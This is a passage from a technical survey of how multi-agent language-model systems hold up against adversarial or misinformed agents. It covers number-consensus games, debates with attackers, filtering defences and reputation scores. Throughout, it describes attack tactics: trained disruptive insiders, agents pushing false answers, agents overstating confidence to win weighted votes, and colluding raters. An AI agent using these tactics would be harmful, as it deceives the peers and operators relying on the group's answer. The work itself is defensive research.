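Ten runs are enough to show that the filter helped, but not to measure small differences. By the Wilson method, which Anand and Pappas use for their plots, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of 72 to 100 percent. One success in ten is compatible with 2 to 40 percent, and three with 11 to 60. The filtered and unfiltered ranges at temperature 0.5 do not overlap, but there is no reason to conclude that four attackers do less harm than two. With two attackers and no filter, the success rate varied from 10 to 70 percent between batches. The main experiment, with 30 runs for each number of attackers,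 also had a success rate of about 100 percent with the filter.

The choice of attackers limits the result more than the number of runs does. Their prompts told some to propose numbers near 50 and others numbers near 0, which are the numbers the filter deletes. Because the attackers are split between the two ends, setting F to their total number also leaves a margin at each end. With four attackers, two on each side, the program deletes two bad numbers and two honest ones from each end. The attackers did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker could propose numbers inside the honest range, which is also a weakness of trimming in consensus networks.

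The prompt also helped the honest agents by instructing them to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. They all ran on the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the experiment does not show whether larger models need the filter or would respond to it in the same way.

The experiment also counted any agreement among the honest agents as a success. That would include a group that attackers had moved to 49, so the experiment does not test whether the filter keeps the result within the honest range.

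### Success with more attackers than 3F+1 allows

With 15 honest agents and F attackers, the total number of agents is at least 3F+1 when F is seven or less. The filter also worked with more than seven attackers. This does not contradict the theorem of Pease, Shostak and Lamport, because the theorem concerns the worst possible attack, and the filter easily handles attackers who propose extreme numbers.

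An agent receives 14 numbers from the other honest agents and F from the attackers. The program deletes 2F of these 14+F numbers, leaving 14−F. With nine attackers, five numbers remain, and all five come from honest agents if the attackers' numbers are all at the two ends of the range.

These attackers also had to send everyone the same message. *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model* (2018) notes that, under this restriction, 2F+1 nodes in a fully connected network are enough to tolerate F attackers. With a suitable protocol, 15 honest agents could therefore withstand up to 14 attackers. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) credits Rabin and Ben-Or with proving that 2F+1 is also the minimum.

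### A filter on the input does not bind the answer

The guarantees for trimming apply only if nodes then average the values they keep. A language model given 12 and 14 may answer 13, but it may also answer 40.

A program could force the model's answer into the range between the agent's own number and the numbers on its list. The honest numbers would then stay in their range, but the group might still never agree. The convergence proof requires every remaining value to have a minimum weight, but a model could repeat its own number in every round. If the program computed the average itself, the guarantee would apply in full, but the model would have no part in the decision.

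*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measures how far models depart from averaging by testing eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 45 true, false and unsettled claims. Each model had a record of giving a claim some probability, learned a peer's probability, and then gave a new one. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of the new probabilities lay outside the range between the two earlier ones. Some of this was drift that also occurred without a peer's message, and correcting for it reduced the share to 4 to 38 percent. When the two earlier probabilities were at least 0.3 apart, the models moved away from the peer in 5 to 24 percent of cases.

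This removes the basis of the convergence argument. If an answer can fall outside the range by up to δ, the gap between the highest and lowest values can grow by up to 2δ in one round. Dhayalkar found that in groups of 12 agents, the gap widened in 6 to 26 percent of rounds, which never happens with plain averaging.

Models may depart from averaging less often in a number game than when judging a factual claim, because a model may already lean toward accepting or rejecting the claim but has no reason to prefer 12 to 14. The near-perfect success of Anand and Pappas's filtered groups suggests that their agents usually stayed close to the list. That evidence comes from one model and one prompt, though, and no theorem guarantees the same behavior with another.

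Classical theory can still predict some features of these groups. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism, and used another model to score their statements. Disagreement halved about as fast as the averaging model predicts from the network's links and weights. But it did no better than chance at predicting whether the group would end up for, neutral or against. The result depended more on the topic, and groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it.

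Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents and likewise found that the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. The model's own drift and the wording of the messages mattered more. With four of the eight models, the populations usually came to believe false claims, although no agent was trying to mislead the others.

### An insider that has learned how the agents respond

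The attackers in Anand and Pappas's experiment followed a fixed instruction. Ju and colleagues instead used honest agents' responses to train an *insider*, an attacker that takes part as an ordinary member. Their main number game had three honest agents and one insider, all linked to each other, with numbers from 0 to 20 and a limit of ten rounds. The agents also sent each other short messages. One honest agent was prompted to be stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral.

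Ju and colleagues tested trimming and confidence filters. Trimming with F = 1 removed the neighbours with the highest and lowest numbers, along with their messages, so each honest agent read only the middle one. The confidence filter hid neighbours that were less confident than the agent itself. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bad agent can overstate its confidence. Ju and colleagues therefore calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output, instead of letting agents report it.

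The table shows how often the honest agents agreed, over 1,000 runs per setting:

| Filter | No attacker | Attacker proposes extreme numbers | Attacker follows a prompt | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 24% | 32% | 14% |
| Trimming | – | 37% | 47% | 23% |
| Confidence | 72% | – | 41% | 14% |

Trimming reduced the harm from every attacker, but filtered groups with the trained insider still succeeded only half as often as unfiltered groups without an attacker. This comparison may overstate how well the filter counters the attack, because trimming seems to make agreement easier in itself, as it did with F = 6 in Anand and Pappas's test. When the attacker proposed random numbers, groups with trimming agreed in 66 percent of runs, compared with 46 percent for unfiltered groups without an attacker. Filtered groups without an attacker might therefore have done considerably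 better than 46 percent.

The confidence filter helped honest agents agree with each other but did not protect them against the trained insider. Confidence is not evidence of honesty, because a model can assign a high probability to its own answer whether or not that answer is meant to help the group.

The group had four members, the classical minimum for one attacker. But the classical guarantee also requires the other three to follow the update rule, and an agent instructed to be stubborn may not do so. The network could then have two members that do not average, although F was 1. Ju and colleagues do not assume that the guarantees carry over, because their filters do not constrain the model's next number.

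More rounds did not solve the problem either. In larger groups without a filter, 62 to 66 percent of runs with the insider still had no agreement after 50 rounds, compared with 36 to 48 percent of runs without the insider. The choice of model mattered more. With the same insider against six other models, success rates ranged from 21 percent for Qwen2.5-32B to 75 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Both models had agreed in about 95 percent of runs without an attacker.

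The insider learned to disrupt the agents in groups without filters and met the filters only in the final test, so Ju and colleagues call it non-adaptive. An insider that also trained against trimming should be at least as disruptive, since it could always fall back on its present behaviour. The 23 percent is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how often such a group would agree under a fully adaptive attack.

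Ju and colleagues found a more effective defence in a second task, in which agents debated multiple-choice questions. The insider cut the honest agents' accuracy from 69 to 25 percent. Trimming raised it to 46 percent, and the confidence filter raised it to 32 percent. Further training the honest agents to prefer the answers they gave when no insider was present restored accuracy to 69 percent. The training changes how the model responds to a misleading message, which a filter on its input cannot do. Ju and colleagues tested this defence only in debates and did not retrain the insider against it.

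## Language-model agents weighing each other's answers in one discussion

In the number games, no number was better than another, so agents had nothing to check a proposal against. When agents discuss a question that has a right answer, each can compare a peer's claim with what it already knows, so one well-informed agent could in principle resist many misinformed ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured how far agents resist misinformed peers when nobody tells them whom to trust.

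### One false claim in a group of ten

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents spend 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. One or three attackers kept arguing for the same plausible false answer. The honest agents received no warning and no instruction to check facts. After every round, the experimenters asked each honest agent for its own answer in a separate call that the other agents could not see.

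Without an attacker, only 0.6 percent of honest agents ended with the false answer, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. One attacker raised this to 44.8 percent and three raised it to 60.5 percent. Honest peers offered little protection. An honest agent alone with an attacker ended with the false answer in 45.6 percent of cases. On the same questions, honest agents in a group of ten with one attacker did so in 39.3 percent of cases, although the attacker wrote only a tenth of the messages instead of half.

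Most of this change did not show in the discussion. With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 percent of turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 percent. Agents that had privately adopted the false answer often hedged or ignored the claim in public, and those that still gave the right answer in private contradicted the false one in only 61.9 percent of their turns. A peer that reads every message therefore cannot tell which agents have changed their answers, whereas an honest node in a consensus network sends the value it holds.

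The private answers could have been just summaries of the discussion, so Huang and colleagues asked each agent again, this time explicitly for its own view. The agents kept 86.4 percent of their false answers.

Honest agents also seemed to pass the claim on. The chance that an agent adopted it in a given round rose from 9 percent when no other honest agent held it to 66 percent when at least five did. Part of this rise may come from differences between the questions, since a claim that has already convinced five agents is probably easier to believe.

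### Misinformed agents that mean no harm

An agent can also spread a false claim because it has read a bad source. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage about the question to one, two or all three agents in a group. All the agents tried to answer correctly. The questions tested common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgement. Two other models had confirmed that the passages were misleading.

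Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three copies of the model that never saw each other's answers. The same number of copies read the misleading passage in the debate and the vote. When one copy had read it, debate was never significantly more accurate than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The two copies that had not read the passage protected the group by outnumbering the third, and discussion did not add to that protection.

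Discussion repaired some errors when two or three agents had read the passage. Debate followed by a vote was up to 24 points more accurate than the vote alone, although one of the three models got worse on the common-sense questions. But a group in which all three agents had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not. In their June 2026 abstract, the same researchers had said that debate reduced the harm compared with a single agent. Their current text says that groups with one misinformed agent appeared robust because the other agents outnumbered it.

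The misinformed agent did harm because it disagreed more often, not because it was more persuasive. Uninformed agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of an uninformed agent they disagreed with. Its answer spread in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first.

### Losing the facts that would expose the lie

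In the third experiment, from *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each honest agent received only some of the facts from a news article, while one malicious agent received false information and argued the opposite side. After three rounds, 58.9 percent of the groups' final outputs contained the false information, and 37.4 percent of the honest agents had included it in their conclusions. Only 12.6 percent of the groups that adopted the false information early had abandoned it by the end.

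GPT-4.1 recognised all of these falsehoods when it had the whole article. Together, the agents started with the facts they needed but lost many of them during the discussion. Even without an attacker, 67.8 percent of the important facts had disappeared from GPT-4.1 agents' statements after three rounds, compared with 19.2 percent when the agents did not interact.

The attacker's effect seems to have been smaller than Wan and colleagues report. They say the attacker cut the survival rate of important facts from 46.5 to 19.3 percent, but the 46.5 percent comes from a different set of questions, about ethical dilemmas. For news, the rate without an attacker was 32.2 percent.

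### Replacing one agent with a different model

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents change their answers for better or worse. Three agents solved hard maths problems, read each other's solutions and revised their own. In one group, all three ran on Llama-3.1-70B. In the others, the third agent ran on gpt-oss-120b instead, and was either honest or instructed to argue confidently for a wrong number.

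The table shows how often honest agents changed their answers in the first revision, and how accurate they were after the last round:

| Third agent | Answers changed | Share of changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honest | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, honest | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-120b, adversarial | 44.2% | 90.0% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues understate the damage the adversary does. They compare the first and last rows of the third column, 89.1 and 90.0 percent, and conclude that the adversary mainly removes the gain an honest newcomer would have brought. But the agents changed their answers far more often with the adversary present, and changes to a wrong answer rose from 11 to about 40 percent of all answers.

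The choice of measure also affects their advice on whether to admit an unknown peer. By their formula, a peer from another model is worth adding unless the probability that it is adversarial exceeds 98 percent. Applying the same formula to final accuracy lowers that threshold to 59 percent.

### Why the findings conflict

One bad agent in ten captured almost half of the others in one experiment, while in another, two uninformed agents could outvote a misinformed third. The experiments differ in who spreads the falsehood and in what counts as damage:

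| Experiment | Source of the false claim | What the others could check | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Attacker that never gives up | Their memory | Each agent's private answer |
| Becker and colleagues | Honest agent with a false passage | Their memory and reasoning | The group's final answer |
| Wan and colleagues | Malicious agent with false evidence | Part of an article | Any trace of the claim in the conclusion |
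| Nilayam and colleagues | Attacker with a wrong solution | Their own calculation | Each agent's revised answer |

A misinformed agent can change its mind, unlike an attacker, which repeats its claim in every round. The measures also differ in strictness. Checking each agent's answer is stricter than checking the group's vote, because the vote can be right even if an honest agent has adopted the falsehood. Wan and colleagues' measure is stricter still, because a conclusion can be right overall and still contain a false detail.

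Becker and colleagues also use a stricter baseline, a vote among three agents. Debate with one misinformed agent looks robust compared with a single misinformed agent answering alone, but not compared with this vote.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

A stubborn node in a consensus network eventually brings everyone to its own value. In Huang and colleagues' groups, the false answer spread quickly in the first four rounds and then levelled off, with many agents still holding the true one. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe discussions with an equation that allows for this. It is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for opinions in groups of people:

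b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief in round t, expressed as a probability for each possible answer. The other terms are:

- s_i, the *innate belief*, which comes from the model's training and instructions;
- γ_i, the agent's *stubbornness*, or the strength with which this innate belief keeps pulling it back;
- α_i, the weight of its present belief relative to its neighbours' beliefs;
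- w_ij, its trust in neighbour j. These values add up to one over all neighbours.

If γ_i is zero for every agent, the equation reduces to plain averaging. Otherwise the agents may settle at different beliefs, each a weighted average of the innate beliefs. Ballotta and Yemini's resilient consensus rule also pulls nodes back to their starting values, but the pull fades so that the nodes can agree.

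The fully connected four-node network shows the effect. Suppose A, B and C use γ = 0.2 and otherwise give all four values equal weight, while D always sends 50. They then settle at 30.6, 31.0 and 31.4. Abedini and colleagues derive three ways to reduce an attacker's influence further, which the example can also illustrate:

| Setting | Average of the honest nodes |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging (γ = 0) | 50.0 |
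| γ = 0.2 | 31.0 |
| γ = 0.2, nine honest nodes with the same starting average | 22.9 |
| γ = 0.5 | 19.6 |
| γ = 0.2, D's share of the average cut from 25% to 5% | 18.3 |

Adding agents raises the running cost, and making agents more stubborn means they learn less from each other and disagree more. With γ = 0.5, for example, A and C end 2 apart instead of 0.8. Abedini and colleagues therefore chose the third option, adjusting the agents' trust in each other during the discussion so that a suspected attacker loses influence while the rest continue to cooperate. They report that this defence also works against attackers that adapt to it, if the parameters suit the situation.

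A consensus node discounts a neighbour by multiplying the neighbour's value by a smaller number. A language model reads its peers' answers as text, so a designer has to either leave out a doubtful message or express low trust in the prompt, for example as a warning. The model may give a message marked this way more or less weight than the designer intended.

Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches discussions across several model families and networks. Yazici and colleagues had found that plain averaging predicts how fast agents converge but not which side they end up on. The Friedkin–Johnsen model should fit any past discussion at least as well as plain averaging, because it includes plain averaging as a special case and has more adjustable parameters. Using parameters estimated from some discussions to predict others would be a harder test.

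The innate belief seems to capture something real. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the majority view after discussion matched the answer the model gave when asked directly in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the network, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. However, the equation keeps every new belief within the range of the beliefs that go into it. Dhayalkar found that models often move outside the range of their own and their peer's earlier beliefs, which the equation can account for only if the innate belief also lies outside that range.

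The equation shows how much a group gains by trusting an attacker less, but not which agent is the attacker. To identify the attacker, agents need a way to judge the answers.

### CP-WBFT: trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use confidence as that guide. Their method, CP-WBFT (Confidence Probe-based Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance), works as follows:

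1. Each agent answers the question.
2. The system assigns each answer a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
4. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest *average* confidence. If two answers tie, the one with more supporters wins.

Step 2 has two versions. In the simpler one, the agent states its confidence along with its answer. In the other, the system reads the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. The system averages one layer's activations over the whole answer and compresses them to 256 numbers. A simple classifier, or *probe*, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on answers they had already marked as right or wrong.

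The paper's most striking claim is that the method works with 85.7 percent of agents faulty. This comes from running the probe version in a fully connected group of seven agents, six of them faulty. Average accuracy rose from 14.3 to 100 percent on both arithmetic word problems and a test of whether models respond appropriately to questions that sound unsafe.

The six faulty agents made honest mistakes rather than lying. They ran on Llama-3-8B, while the good agent ran on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, Zheng and colleagues selected ten questions to create a clear gap between strong and weak models. The starting accuracy was 14.3 percent, or one in seven, as it would be if the good agent were always right and the others always wrong. The probes therefore had to pick out one correct answer among six wrong ones. They did so perfectly on these questions, but their accuracy on larger test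 sets was between 84 and 95 percent.

The version with stated confidence did less well. On arithmetic, the accuracy of a fully connected group rose from 70 to 90 percent. The faulty agents in that test ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and must have been right at least 65 percent of the time for the group to start at 70 percent. On the safety questions, accuracy rose only from 25.7 to 30.0 percent, and in some other networks it fell.

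A lying agent can defeat this version by claiming full confidence. Because step 4 compares averages, a single agent that reports 1.0 outweighs six that agree on another answer and each report 0.95.

The probes need access to every agent's activations, though they do not rely on an agent's own statement. An operator that runs all the agents on its own machines has this access. A company that reaches a model only through a commercial interface usually does not, and an outsider that runs its own agent could send false activations. The probes also need labeled answers for training, and the best layer to probe varied with the model and sometimes with the task.

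### Self-Anchored Consensus: rating what others send

In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the method of Lee and colleagues, the receiver judges each answer itself and ignores the sender's claimed confidence. Each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question alone and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. The rating comes from a prompt that asks its model whether the answer is correct.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
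3. It rates each neighbour's answer with the same prompt.
4. Among the answers it rated below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. Its model reads the remaining answers with their ratings and writes a new answer, or keeps the old one if none of the others is better. It rates the result and returns to step 2.

SAC adapts trimming to text answers. W-MSR removes values at both ends because a false number may be too high or too low, while SAC removes only the lowest-rated answers.

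The network has to be (F+1)-robust, a property that guarantees enough links between different parts of the network. Each agent then has at least F+1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after filtering. At least one agent's answers can also reach all the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable agents stay connected, but this does not follow, because the agent that can reach everyone may be the adversary. (F+1)-robustness is also not enough in general for W-MSR when each node may have F bad neighbours.

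The other guarantee is that an agent keeps only answers it rates at least as high as its lowest-rated answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns these ratings itself, so if it wrongly rates a reliable agent's correct answer at 0.1, it can keep a false answer rated 0.2 without violating the guarantee.

Lee and colleagues tested SAC against CP-WBFT with stated confidence. Most groups had four strong agents, two weaker ones and an adversary that sent a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. In the last row, there were three adversaries and no weaker agents. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in fully connected groups:

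| Questions | Strong agents' model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 (olympiad qualifier) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 (student competition) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC prevented the collapse, but in all four tests the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring everyone else. In the last test, a simple majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents had solved every problem. SAC helped weaker agents more. On a larger set of 500 maths problems, their scores rose from 42 to 55 percent, while the strong agents' scores rose from 68 to 72 percent.

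The discussion is also expensive. Seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a vote.

### Why the classical limits do not apply

SAC worked when three of seven agents were bad, and CP-WBFT worked when six were, although the classical limit for seven nodes is two. These results are consistent with the theorem of Pease, Shostak and Lamport, which assumes that a receiver has no evidence except the messages it gets.

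An answer can include evidence that the receiver can check. If six agents say that 91 is prime and a seventh says that it is 7 × 13, the receiver can multiply and see that the seventh is right. Like the trust observations in robot networks, this check gives the receiver information that no vote among the senders can override.

The agents in the experiments also had an easier task than the one the theorem covers. As in the number games with a filter, they did not face the worst possible attack. They had to find a correct answer that some of them already knew, whereas the theorem covers any starting values, including ones that nobody can check.

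### Errors that similar models share

A receiver's ability to check an answer is limited by what it knows, and agents that run on the same model tend to have the same gaps. If they all make the same mistake, each is likely to approve it in the others. Lee and colleagues say SAC's main weakness is a related failure, in which an overconfident agent gives correct answers low ratings, discards them and stays wrong.

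Voting is a simple way to see how much agents' errors overlap. If three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. In Becker and colleagues' experiments without false passages, a vote among three copies of the same model changed accuracy by at most 4 points compared with a single copy. Nilayam and colleagues' all-Llama group also suggests overlapping errors, since no agent in it lied, yet nine in ten changes ended in a wrong answer.

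An honest peer running a different model can help even when an attacker is present. Nilayam and colleagues measured how often at least one of two honest agents ended up wrong on problems that both had initially solved. With two honest Llama agents and an adversarial one, this happened in 30.8 percent of cases. Replacing one of the honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced the figure to 6.1 percent.

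However, the figure includes the newcomer's own answers, and gpt-oss-120b may be better at maths. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the models making different errors. Separating the two effects would require a newcomer as accurate as the agent it replaced.

### Claims an agent cannot check

Some claims concern facts that only the sender can observe. If D reports a temperature of 50 degrees, a language model may give the report a low rating because rooms are rarely that hot, but it cannot check whether D is next to a fire. If D is, the low rating penalises an honest sensor for an unusual reading. Wan and colleagues' agents had a similar problem, because the fact that exposed the falsehood might be in another agent's part of the article.

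An agent that knows the right answer may still adopt a false one from its peers, and a model's accuracy alone does not predict how often this will happen. In one of Huang and colleagues' question sets, the models HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85 percent of the answers before the discussion. With three attackers in the group, HY3 agents ended with the false answer on 25 percent of the facts they had known, and GPT-OSS-120B agents did so on 80 percent.

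### Arguments written to persuade

A receiver that rates answers also reads the arguments for them, some of which the attacker writes. Lee and colleagues' adversaries did not try to earn high ratings. Nilayam and colleagues' adversary came closer to this by giving a plausible wrong number with confident reasoning. Its peers' final accuracy was 22 percent instead of 42 percent. SAC's results do not show how it would perform against an attacker that had learned which arguments its raters accept.

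Becker and colleagues found that it can help a little to add one sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but only where the other two agents did not already determine the outcome.

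They also tried a separate agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2 and 25 percent of the final answers but never improved accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already settled on their answers. In Huang and colleagues' groups with three attackers, about 80 percent of the eventual conversions had happened by the fourth of 16 rounds, so a check at the end of a discussion comes too late to prevent most of them.

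## Reputation scores for language-model agents over many tasks

Agents that work together on a series of tasks can also judge each other by past work. A reputation needs an identity that stays the same from task to task, a record stored under that identity, and a verdict on each past contribution. The first two are mostly bookkeeping. ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, already includes a registry for posting and retrieving feedback about agents. But *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the feedback in such registries is rarely based on interactions that anyone can verify.

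The hard part of scoring an agent is reaching a verdict on whether its answer is right. A node in a consensus network can compute a residual, but an agent's essay or proof has no predicted value to compare it with. A system that could always tell right answers from wrong ones would not need reputations, because it could just pick a right answer. Reputations help when the verdict comes too late for the current task, takes too many resources to obtain every time, or is unreliable for one answer but reliable on average. The systems below get the verdict from an outside judge, the agents' peers, or a small model trained to check answers.

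### A judge that grades the team's answer

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score, which starts at 0.5. For each question, the system does the following:

1. The agents answer and may revise their answers after reading each other's. A coordinator, a language model that the system trusts, combines the answers and takes the credibility scores into account.
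2. A judge, another language model, gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 and 1.
3. The judge reads the discussion and divides the responsibility for the answer among the agents. In the published examples, these contribution scores add up to one.
4. The system updates each agent's credibility:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

The learning rate η sets how quickly scores change. If the agents do not communicate with each other, the system can instead compute contributions as Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward from adding its answer to those of a subgroup, taken over all subgroups. This requires a reward for every subgroup, and there are 31 subgroups with five agents and about a million with 20.

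Suppose A and B are honest, C, D and E are adversarial, and η is 0.1. The team gets the first question wrong (r = −1), mainly because of the adversaries, and the second one right (r = 1), mainly because of A and B:

| | Start | Contribution to wrong answer | Score after round 1 | Contribution to right answer | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.498 | 0.35 | 0.515 |
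| C, D and E, each | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.485 | 0.10 | 0.490 |

If such rounds kept alternating, it would take 17 of them before A and B together outweighed the three adversaries in a weighted vote.

The published examples do not follow the published formula. In the examples, an agent that contributed less than a fifth to a wrong answer gains credibility, but under the formula it would lose some. The numbers fit if the system first subtracts an equal share, 0.2, from each contribution and η is about 0.1. Both versions give the same scores to three decimals after two rounds in these examples, but the difference matters over a longer period. Under the published formula, every contributor gains whenever the team is right, so an adversary in a successful team can become more credible without helping much.

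### Adversarial majorities, and who supplies the reward

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran most of their tests with three adversaries among five agents, all running on small open models. With Qwen2.5-7B and randomly chosen links, adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy on school maths problems from 65 to 75.5 percent. They report gains of between 6 and 30 points for every model and benchmark, but the changes in their table range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51.

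On the school maths problems, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring, even though most of the voters were adversaries. The adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer, so the majority was not always hostile. On multiple-choice maths and statistics questions, credibility scoring stayed at about 31 percent accuracy with one to four adversaries, while methods without scores never exceeded 24 percent. That accuracy is stable but not high, since guessing among four options would give 25 percent. In another test with four adversaries, credibility scoring's lead may come partly from also using the scores to order the agents in a chain, since the rival methods used an unordered chain.

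GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the agents, acted as judge and set the reward. Replacing it with Llama-3.2-3B reduced accuracy on the school maths problems by 54 percent. Even GPT-4o mini often accepted wrong programs, although it had a reference solution and a set of tests.

Outside experiments, operators usually have no reference solution, because they would not need to ask a question they could already answer. Some tasks provide a reward later, such as when a forecast comes true or a program runs without errors. For the rest, the operator needs a judge that can grade the answer, and Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving such a judge the task itself might be more effective.

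### Peers that rate each other

In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each agent in a team proposes a solution and the other agents rate it, without an outside judge. The agent's score w is the average of these ratings, each weighted in proportion to e raised to the power of the rater's reputation. If w reaches a threshold, the agent's own reputation r rises by 0.1 × w × (1 − r). Otherwise it falls by 0.1 × w × r.

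The second formula seems to be a mistake. Lou and colleagues say that an agent with a lower score should lose more reputation, but under the formula an agent with a score of zero loses none.

The weights also do little to silence bad raters. Reputations lie between 0 and 1, so the most trusted rater counts only 2.7 times as much as the least trusted. Suppose C, D and E rate each other's wrong answers at 1 and everyone else's right answers at 0. A and B are honest and rate right answers at 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the scores are:

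| | All reputations equal | A and B at 1, the others at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A's right answer | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| C's wrong answer | 0.65 | 0.49 |

With equal reputations, only the colluders' answers pass. Even if the system had perfectly identified the colluders, A's right answer would still fail. Two colluders among five are enough to make every honest answer fail when reputations are equal, though their own wrong answers then fail too. Giving false ratings also doesn't lower the rater's reputation, because an agent's reputation depends only on the ratings its solutions receive.

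Lou and colleagues ran teams of 6, 12 or 18 agents on DeepSeek-R1 and prompted some to give mostly wrong answers, to simulate both poor ability and malice. The rating prompt asked for strict grading and did not mention the agent's ability. Within 30 programming tasks, the reputations of the able agents rose and those of the poor ones fell. With 18 agents to choose from, DRF solved 92.9 percent of programming tasks, compared with 88.3 percent for the best competing method. This is evidence that honest peers can recognise poor work, but the peers were all copies of one capable model, and the experiments did not include lying raters.

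### Direct experience and discounted reports

A separate record for raters would make false ratings costly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, borrow this idea from ad-hoc networks, in which devices pass on messages without a central controller. In their system, RAPS, each agent keeps three records of every peer:

- its own experience of the peer's messages;
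- the peer's reliability as a witness about others;
- an overall reputation, which combines the agent's own experience with reports from witnesses.

Each record is a pair of counts for bad and good evidence, as in the Beta records that vehicles keep of each other, and older evidence counts for less. A *watchdog*, a language-model call, checks each message the agent receives and adds to the first and third records. When a witness reports its own experience of a peer, the agent compares the report with the reputation it already holds for that peer. If the two differ by more than a set multiple of their combined uncertainty, the agent trusts the witness less. Otherwise, the agent multiplies the witness's counts by a discount factor below 1 and adds them to the peer's reputation.

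This test works well once an agent has experience of its own. Suppose A has seen ten messages from D, all of them bad, and D's accomplice C reports 19 good ones. The report differs from A's record by 9.8 times the combined uncertainty, so A rejects it if the limit is, for instance, 2.

If A has never dealt with D, however, C's report differs by only 1.5 and passes. With a discount factor of 0.2, the report lowers A's estimate of the probability that D will misbehave from 50 to 19 percent. If an honest agent B then reports 14 bad messages and one good one, B's report differs by 4.2. A therefore rejects the honest report and trusts B less. Agents without experience benefit most from second-hand reports, but they are also the easiest for colluders to mislead.

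Two details of the published rules would help them further. A witness reports its whole record each time, so C's 19 messages count again whenever A asks. An agent also accepts reports that fail the comparison if the witness's trust value is high enough. In the published notation, a high value means that the witness has often failed, so the inequality is presumably reversed.

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with adversaries that gave misleading reasoning:

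| Truthful and adversarial agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

A single agent answering alone scored 81.7 percent, about the same as the group when three in five agents were adversaries. The group still did far better than the other systems in the test, the best of which scored 32 percent. The watchdogs ran on the same model as the agents, and that model could answer most of these questions by itself. The adversaries attacked with misleading answers, so the table does not measure how well the trust records for witnesses work against false reports.

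### MiniRep: checking the record and the current answer

In the systems so far, apart from the watchdog in RAPS, a verdict affects only later tasks. MiniRep also checks each answer before it counts. It works with any group whose members answer the same question, and it combines their answers as follows:

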